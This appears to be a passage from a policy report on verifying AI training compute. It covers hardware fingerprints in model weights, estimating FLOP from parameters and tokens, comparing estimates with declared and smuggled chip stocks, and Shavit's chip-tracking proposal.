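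The fingerprint forms when a developer generates the model's starting weights, before training begins. The developer could then train the model on a different system, or use several types of chip during the run. A Blackwell match therefore shows only that someone had access to at least one Blackwell chip when the starting weights were created. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so how strongly a match indicates the training hardware depends largely on whether developers normally generate the starting weights on the same hardware they use for training.

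The 24 models with known hardware provide some evidence that developers tend to generate a model's starting weights on the same type of chip they train it on. Developers who publish this information usually describe the chips they trained on, while the fingerprint comes from the chips that generated the starting weights. If developers often used different types for the two jobs, some of the 24 comparisons should have disagreed, but none did. The matches also change from Hopper to Blackwell over time at all four companies, as one would expect if each company had moved its training to a newer cluster.

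This is still an inference, and it may be weaker for a company with something to hide than for one that describes its hardware openly. Some developers also reportedly use a mix of hardware. Hugging Face notes that many people have reported DeepSeek training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the company has not disclosed this in its technical documents. The same study found Ascend in Zhipu's published training documentation, while DePue found that Zhipu's newest readable models match Hopper. These two findings may concern different models, but if they concern the same one, it would be a clear example of a developer starting a model on one company's chips and training it on another's.

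Unemployment Labs writes in its summary that the fingerprint supports, "without proving" it, the inference that the developer trained the model on the type of chip that started it. Its estimate that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips depends on this inference.

The fingerprint also passes from a base model to its descendants. Kimi K2.7-Code still matches Hopper in most of its weights because Moonshot built it on an older model. Similarly, a European university that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash could produce a model with a Blackwell fingerprint without ever having used a Blackwell chip. An analyst should therefore test a model's ancestry before drawing any conclusion from its hardware fingerprint.

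### Place, ownership and legality

The weights contain no information about where a chip was or who owned it. A B200 in Shanghai and a B200 in Malaysia produce the same starting values from the same seed.

A Chinese developer could realistically use either smuggled chips or chips it accesses remotely. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the two together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of the remote capacity is in South-East Asia. Unemployment Labs cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance.

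The fingerprint can narrow an investigation. If a company claims to have only Hopper chips, but one of its own models has starting weights from a Blackwell chip, investigators can ask it to explain the discrepancy. DePue does not claim to have shown where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. Answering those questions would take shipping records, cloud contracts or witnesses.

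### What the press got wrong

Several news outlets reported that DePue had shown which chips the developers trained their models on. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* said there was strong evidence of training on Blackwell. According to Owen, TechCrunch also wrote that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips. A Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story, *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), makes the same claim but adds that the companies may not have trained the models entirely on Nvidia chips and did not necessarily break the law.

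*Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) makes two further mistakes. It states that the four companies began training on Nvidia chips only in the previous six months, but their earlier models match Hopper chips, which Nvidia also makes, and DeepSeek had openly described using them. It also treats the finding as a sign that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation, obtained Blackwell chips illegally, although a model's weights don't identify who supplied the chips.

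Emergent wrote that the patterns were consistent only with Blackwell, but the same article later describes the AMD alternative. Emergent also listed a model called "M3.1-Flash", which is not among the six.

DePue is partly responsible. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces the post in which he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. A heading in the report itself describes the six models as ones that "read as Blackwell-trained", although the summary explains that the fingerprint doesn't prove this. An agency that publishes such findings should put the narrower claim in the headline, since many readers will read only that.

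### Replication and replies

DePue published the code and samples of the weights on GitHub so that others could repeat some of the experiments. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November. Neither a full replication nor a detailed technical criticism seems to have appeared so far. For now, the strongest evidence comes from a single group, although its result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash should be easy to confirm or refute.

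A useful replication could have two stages. A laboratory would first check the match by using the published seeds to regenerate the surviving rows on Hopper, Blackwell and AMD chips. A team that had not seen DePue's answers would then write its own search program and apply it to the same models, to check whether the method reliably finds the match. Neither stage would establish where the developers trained their models.

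The four companies do not appear to have responded publicly to the report. The closest to a response came from MiniMax, whose chief executive, Yan Junjie, reportedly told staff on 20 November that the company would speed up its move to Huawei and Alibaba chips and reduce its dependence on Nvidia. 东方财富网's *MiniMax创始人：加快采用华为和阿里AI芯片 减少对英伟达依赖* (2026) attributes this account to one employee, citing the news site The Information. The account suggests that MiniMax depends on Nvidia chips, but it doesn't identify the type or confirm anything about M3.

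As in the Pangu dispute, a company could rebut the finding by showing an outside examiner its training logs and early checkpoints. In this case, it would also show the program that generated the starting weights.

### How long the method will stay useful

A developer who knows about the method could avoid leaving the fingerprint, but developers had little reason to think about it before DePue's report. Earlier in 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove technical signs of American hardware, Deccan Herald reported. Both V4 models, which DeepSeek released in April, still carried the fingerprint, so DeepSeek may not have known it was there.

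Now that the method is public, analysts can expect to learn the most from models that developers started before November 2026, including some not yet released. For later models, a Blackwell match will still be informative, but the lack of one will be weak evidence that the developer had no Blackwell chips. A Hopper match will not rule out newer chips either, because the developer may have trained the model on them or built it on older weights.

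## Estimating how much compute went into a model

A hardware fingerprint can come from a single chip, so it doesn't show how large a training run was. To estimate the run's compute, an analyst multiplies the model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six, then adds an allowance for post-training. Most of the error usually comes from the token count.

### Counting the active parameters

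A model's configuration file lists its layers and experts and how many experts process each token, so an analyst can add up the parameters each token uses. The analyst still has to decide which parameters to count. The largest model in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family uses 23.6 billion parameters per token, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Including those tables would add 3.1 billion parameters and raise the estimate by 13%.

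Some models have no single active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" activated parameters, so an analyst who doesn't know which figure applied during training could misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

The rule of thumb also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the simple estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and the error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

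A much larger error arises when a developer has cut a model down from a bigger one. *UberWeb* (2026) puts Llama 3.2 1B at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, based on its size and 9 trillion training tokens. But Meta made it by pruning a model with 8 billion parameters, and the same method puts that model's training at about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 13 times as much. Analysts should therefore test a model's lineage before they estimate its compute.

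### Bounding the training tokens

No known method can determine the number of training tokens from a model's weights. Even *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), which tries to find data equivalent to what a developer used for fine-tuning, assumes the number of training steps is known.

If the developer has published the number of steps and the tokens per step, the analyst can multiply them. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses this method for models on Hugging Face, or else multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes through it. If neither is available, the analyst has to compare the model with similar ones:

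| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |

The figures for the newer models come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Token counts in the table differ by a factor of about two, but tokens per parameter differ by a factor of six. An analyst will therefore usually get a better estimate by assuming a typical token count than by scaling the count to the model's size. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, both in or near the table's range.

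The common rule that efficient training uses 20 tokens per parameter is an unreliable way to estimate how many tokens a model was trained on. Using total parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 trillion for V4-Pro, both close to the actual counts. For V4-Flash it gives 5.7 trillion, less than a fifth of the actual count.

Analysts should also check what a published compute figure covers. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares several small models on one chart. One model's figure includes only a late stage of training, and the figure for Qwen3.5 is based on the assumption that it was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3.

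### Adding post-training

Post-training used to take a negligible share of a model's compute. For DeepSeek-V3 it took 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. The share grew when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the research group Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so 30% may be too low a ceiling for a model released now.

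A small addition to a compute estimate can put a model over a legal threshold. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule of thumb gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Post-training equal to 4% of that figure would put the total above the threshold.

### Combining the errors

Suppose a developer releases a model with 50 billion active parameters and publishes nothing about its training. An analyst might assume these values:

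| Quantity | Best estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, including what the rule omits | 50 billion | 1.1 |
| Training tokens | 23 trillion | 1.55 |
| Addition for post-training | 15% | 1.15 |

The best estimate is 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (23 × 10^12) × 1.15, or 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If all three errors went the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 2.0. Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst can combine them like this:

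ln(combined factor) = √(ln² 1.1 + ln² 1.55 + ln² 1.15)

The combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.6, which gives a range of 5.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. This range includes the EU threshold, so the analyst could not tell whether the model had passed it. If the developer proved its token count, the factor would fall to about 1.2, so asking for that number would help more than refining the other estimates.

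When an inspectorate adds up compute estimates for several models from one developer, the errors don't always cancel. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, ran 50,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In each simulation they used the same utilisation for all models, because they thought it depended mostly on conditions the models shared. The inspectorate should do the same, or its range for the total will be too narrow.

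### The DeepSeek-V3 check

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test the method. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run should have taken about 2.6 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training and 2.788 million in total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

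The close match depends partly on choosing 35%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, which would give 1.5 to 4.6 million hours. *Dion3* (2026) treats 40% as typical for large mixture-of-experts models on H100s. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which have slower connections between chips.

The estimate also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the chip's peak speed, but the 35% is a share of the 16-bit peak. An analyst who applied 35% to the 8-bit peak would have predicted only 1.3 million hours.

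DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours, so the check shows only that its figures are consistent. If it had understated both in the same proportion, they would still have matched.

### From compute to a number of chips

Unemployment Labs used the same arithmetic to estimate how many Blackwell chips each Chinese developer needed. It assumed 35% utilisation and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. It gave no separate figure for Kimi K3.1-Pro, which may come from the same run as K3.

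| Model | Fewest chips | Most likely number | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The ranges for the number of chips are wide even where the compute is fairly certain. DeepSeek published the parameters and tokens for both V4 models, yet the top of the range is eight times the bottom for V4-Pro and 18 times for V4-Flash. Most of that spread must come from converting FLOP into chips. A two-month run needs 1.5 times as many chips as a three-month run, and a run at 20% utilisation needs three times as many as one at 60%. Uncertainty about the number format can add another factor of two. At the extremes, these three factors multiply to nine. If the developer hasn't published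 the token count, the range should be wider still.

Unemployment Labs tested its method on DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that training used 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. However, the estimate depends on the length of the run. A run of 2.6 million chip-hours would take 2,000 to 2,600 chips if it lasted six to eight weeks, but only 1,200 to 1,800 if it lasted two to three months. DeepSeek's figures imply about 54 days of pre-training, which falls within the shorter period. For a secret run, the analyst would have to guess the duration.

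### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, partly to work out how the EU could verify the compute that developers declare. They recommend that each developer report two estimates, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chips, hours and utilisation. The regulator would use the geometric mean of the two. Across 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two.

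If the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, or contradicted other information from the developer, Erben and colleagues would treat that as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then demand the underlying inputs, make its own estimate from the electricity used in training, or ask cloud companies how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Cloud records would be harder to get, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and a developer could split its work among several providers.

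The tenfold test would catch only gross errors. A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 3 × 10^25 would understate its compute by a factor of 3.3 and still pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with each other can't reliably expose fraud.

The hardware and parameter estimates may also be less independent than they look. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second. If the hardware estimate uses that figure, the chips and hours cancel out, leaving the parameter estimate again. For an independent check, a regulator needs to get the utilisation from another source, such as chip logs or a comparable run by another company.

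### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only the work that produced the released weights. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU hours excludes earlier research and experiments on V3's design and data. The final run used 2,048 H800s, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with the trading firm High-Flyer and also used for other work.

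Estimates based on a finished model miss the compute used in abandoned runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how its team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens. The finished model, SmolLM3, was trained on 11 trillion, so the abandoned run added about 9% to the compute.

Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it, because a developer may discard most of what it generates. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. A developer that keeps one of every 100 answers therefore uses about 33 times as much compute on generation as on one pass of training on the answers it keeps. Some developers avoid synthetic data, as Microsoft AI did in pre-training MAI-Thinking-1, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction for it.

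Rollouts cause a similar problem. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it.

DeepSeek-V4's post-training combined several of these hidden uses of compute. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. Someone who downloads V4-Pro gets one set of weights and can't tell from its size how many specialists DeepSeek trained or for how long.

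### How much larger the total is

The best evidence comes from company spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI took the spending figure from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter. It had to estimate the cost of the final runs, and for GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

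Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public in January 2026:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

These ratios compare spending, and the ratios in FLOP are probably lower, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If OpenAI's other work had half the utilisation of its final runs, its total compute would have been about six times that of the final runs in FLOP, instead of ten. The spending also covers everything a company was developing, including models it had not yet released, so an analyst can't simply multiply one model's compute by four or ten.

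The final training run may become an even poorer guide to the total compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Staying under a per-run threshold

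A developer subject to a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run might train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, of which 5 trillion are synthetic.

| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 9.0 |
| Post-training of the released model | 0.5 |
| Four specialist models that it learned from | 4.0 |
| A run abandoned after 18 trillion tokens | 5.4 |
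| Synthetic data, keeping one token in ten | 5.0 |
| 160 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each | 16.0 |
| **Total** | **39.9** |

The final run and its post-training used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer stayed within the limit. An analyst with the weights and the correct token count would reach the same conclusion. But the whole project used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as much.

The EU's rules fall in between. They count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exclude exploratory research, so this developer would have to declare at least 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. If the developer didn't report it, an inspectorate that looked only at the weights would miss the violation.

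### Counting runs or totals

An agreement that counts only final runs is much easier to verify, because the developer can calculate the figure in advance and outsiders can estimate it after release. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded experiments because they see them as contributing more to general progress than to a particular model. A limit on final runs also constrains imitators. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can learn from others and skip much of the experimentation, but it still has to train its own model. If an agreement limited only total compute, and set the limit high enough to cover a pioneer's experiments, an imitator could put nearly all of that compute into one very large run.

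The drawback is that developers would have a reason to move compute out of the final run. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. Their proposed rule would count only the largest component, so the combined model would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They concede that developers could use the rule to hide compute, and suggest changing it if anyone does.

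Counting total compute would remove that incentive, but someone would have to decide which model each experiment belonged to, and one experiment might inform several models or none. An agreement could avoid this by limiting each developer's total compute per year. Inspectors would then need chip records and electricity data, since released models reveal only part of the total.

A low threshold for individual runs would have some of the same effect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to report every run above 10^22 FLOP, so all 160 experiments in the example would need approval. It also bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out the final run. But many small runs can add up to a large project, so a treaty meant to restrain development as a whole should limit both individual runs and annual totals. Model forensics could help enforce the limit on individual runs,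 but could reveal a breach of the annual limit only if the compute used to train the released models alone exceeded it.

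## Comparing the estimate with declared chip stocks

Once analysts have estimated how much compute a model took, they can compare it with the most that the declared chips could have supplied:

ceiling = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

If the estimate is above the ceiling, it may be too high, the declaration may be incomplete, or the developer may have used chips that the rules didn't require anyone to declare.

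Suppose a state has declared 20,000 H100-equivalents, and its only large developer releases a model. At 35% utilisation the chips perform about 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP a second, so they could supply 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Analysts estimate that training the model took 10^26 FLOP, but they could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The true figure could be as low as 3.3 × 10^25, which the declared chips could supply in 56 days. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the developer used undeclared chips, even though the best estimate is nearly twice what the declared chips could supply in 90 days.

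An estimate of 5 × 10^26 looks much worse for the developer, because its low end, 1.7 × 10^26, is three times what the chips could supply in 90 days. However, that ceiling assumes both a 90-day run and 35% utilisation. In a year at the same utilisation, the chips could supply 2.2 × 10^26, and they would reach the low end of the estimate after about 280 days. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the 90-day ceiling would be 9.2 × 10^25. An inspectorate should therefore calculate the ceiling with the longest run and the highest utilisation it considers possible before accusing a developer.

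Delivery dates and the developer's other work can often rule out the longest runs. Chips that arrived in May can't have trained a model for nine months by September. A developer that claims a very long run must also have had enough compute for its other work. In the example, even the low end of the estimate would use three quarters of the year's capacity, leaving about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for everything else. If the developer released a second model that year and it needed more than this, the declared chips could not have trained both. Experiments often take more compute than the final runs, which makes the claim even harder to believe.

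### How large a hidden run must be

Let *D* be the ceiling and *k* the factor by which the estimate could be wrong. The inspectorate finds a discrepancy only if the estimate divided by *k* is greater than *D*, so the estimate has to exceed *kD*. With a 90-day ceiling and a threefold error, that threshold is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A run of exactly *kD* would still go undetected about half the time, because the analysts are as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it. For near-certain detection, the run must be larger than *k*²*D*, so that even a low estimate exceeds *kD*. If *k* covers 90% of the analysts' errors, with the rest split evenly between underestimates and overestimates, a run of *k*²*D* has a 95% chance of being detected. An honest run that used the whole ceiling *D* would cause a false alarm 5% of the time.

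| Estimate could be wrong by a factor of | Run with an even chance of showing (FLOP) | Run with a 95% chance of showing (FLOP) | H100s needed for the larger run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 180,000 |
| 1.6 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 51,000 |
| 1.2 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 29,000 |

A developer that secretly doubled its stock to 40,000 chips and used them all for 90 days would have about a 27% chance of being discovered if the estimate had a threefold error, and 78% if the error were a factor of 1.6. But the test cannot detect a secret run that needs less compute than the ceiling if the developer can attribute the run to its declared chips. The test is most useful against a developer whose declared stock is small for the model it wants to train.

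### Counting chips from sales and customs records

Until a treaty requires states to declare their chips, analysts have to estimate stocks from the outside. Inspectors could then use the same estimates to check whether a declaration was complete.

One way is to start from what the producers sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most producers do not disclose exact sales, although Nvidia has given useful totals for its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The estimates can contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026, after the team found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This had inflated the estimated total by 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is 50 times the declared stock in the example.

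Sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI uses customs records to locate them. These records work fairly well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the world's AI compute, because many of the chips in China are slower models. A register that gave only the number of chips would therefore be of little use. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a state could hide more than half its compute by declaring B200s as H100s.

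Customs codes are also too broad. Tom's Hardware points out that a single code can cover both AI servers and cheap laptops. Smugglers can also declare goods under the wrong code. In October 2026, Malaysia reported seizing $12.2 million of servers with AI chips that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

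Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade can reveal some undeclared shipments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Traders would create such a gap if they hid the servers' destination when exporting them from Malaysia but declared them on arrival, since China does not ban the chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' figures often disagree over goods in transit, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

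Sizov cites this analysis for a claim that about two million advanced chips reached China through such schemes in those two years. Epoch AI's own estimate for all smuggling in the period is about 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is 1.1 million.

### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same flow.

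The first approach starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is based on a shortfall of 50,000 chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then discounts the allegations for error and scales them up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, a range that changes the total by a factor of eight. Because smuggling data alone can't establish the detection rate, Epoch AI drew partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This approach gives a median of 530,000.

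The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. The sales data are rough. For its own earlier estimate, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

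Epoch AI compares its results with the CNAS estimate and with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. All figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | — | — |
| Zakaria | — | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

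The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Epoch AI also combined two estimates of its own into a range narrower than either one's. This is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent, and some of the same cases appear in both.

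Shipment records confirm only a tiny part of the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data.

### Chinese chips and the national total

Chips that a country makes and uses at home never pass through customs, so analysts have to estimate production. Chinese-made chips are still a fairly small part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States.

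If smugglers supplied roughly a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI believes, the country had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million from demand. A colleague of the author got nearly the same number from supply, and they did not share their estimates until both had finished, but the author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

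With a stock that large, comparing a model with the national total is almost pointless. Unemployment Labs thought Kimi K3 needed at most 8,000 Blackwell chips, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1% of a national stock of two million, and the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is many times larger. The comparison can work for a single company with a known stock, or for a state that has few chips. An agency can't use it to show that China as a whole has more chips than it admits.

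Finding out how many chips one Chinese company has is harder. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note advises treating data on known Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems. An agency that treated such a list as a company's full stock would find many discrepancies simply because the list is incomplete.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Renting is the most important reason that a developer's declared chip stock may fall short of the estimate. Epoch AI warns in *Data on AI Chip Owners* that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and notes elsewhere that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. In a register of chip owners, both would appear to have far too few chips for their models.

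Chinese companies can legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a December 2025 deal in which Tencent paid $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips amount to about 37,500 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the declared stock in the example. If the developer in the example had rented the same capacity and combined it with its declared chips, it could have reached the low end of the 5 × 10^26 estimate in 97 days.

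*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that US companies sold from 2022 to 2025. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of those 9 million, they would gain compute equal to nearly half of what is inside China.

A developer can also carry its training data abroad by hand instead of sending it over the internet. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to Fortune (2025). Inspectors who counted only the chips in China could not have accounted for those models. The chain of leases can also be longer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies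 in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. A useful register would therefore have to record who rents each cluster as well as who owns it, and inspectors would have to add up a developer's chips across several countries.

Licensed sales can also make an estimate out of date. Since January 2026, the US government has been able to license exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit up to a million chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a million licensed H200s would increase China's estimated stock by about half.

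Chips used for inference, the work of answering users' requests, cannot be used for training at the same time. If the developer in the example used half its chips for inference, the ceiling for 90 days of training would fall to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But a developer can move chips from one job to the other within hours, and outsiders rarely know how it divided them, so any deduction for inference is usually a guess. If a gap appears only after that deduction, the inspectorate has a reason to ask for usage records. If the estimate exceeds the full ceiling, inference makes the gap harder to explain.

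### Shavit's proposal to track chips and log their use

An inspectorate could avoid much of this guesswork if it knew who owned each chip and how it had been used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for recording both.

Governments would monitor the factories that make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023, and follow each chip to its owner. A shared directory would list the owner of every chip, with updates for resale or damage. The chips would then log their own use:

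1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, data and intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run, on computers both sides trust, to check that the transcript is genuine.

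Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips. Only copies saved after a run passes the limit are incriminating, so suppose the run passes 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 10^25. To do the second 10^25 within a month, the developer would need at least 19% of the 20,000 declared chips, even at full speed. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of saving one during that month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has an 18% chance of holding evidence, and the chance that at least one of 12 chips does is 1 − 0.82^12, or about 91%. For a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips, Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could do the work, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

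Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody has a proven way to detect a carefully forged transcript. Chips can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find those chips.

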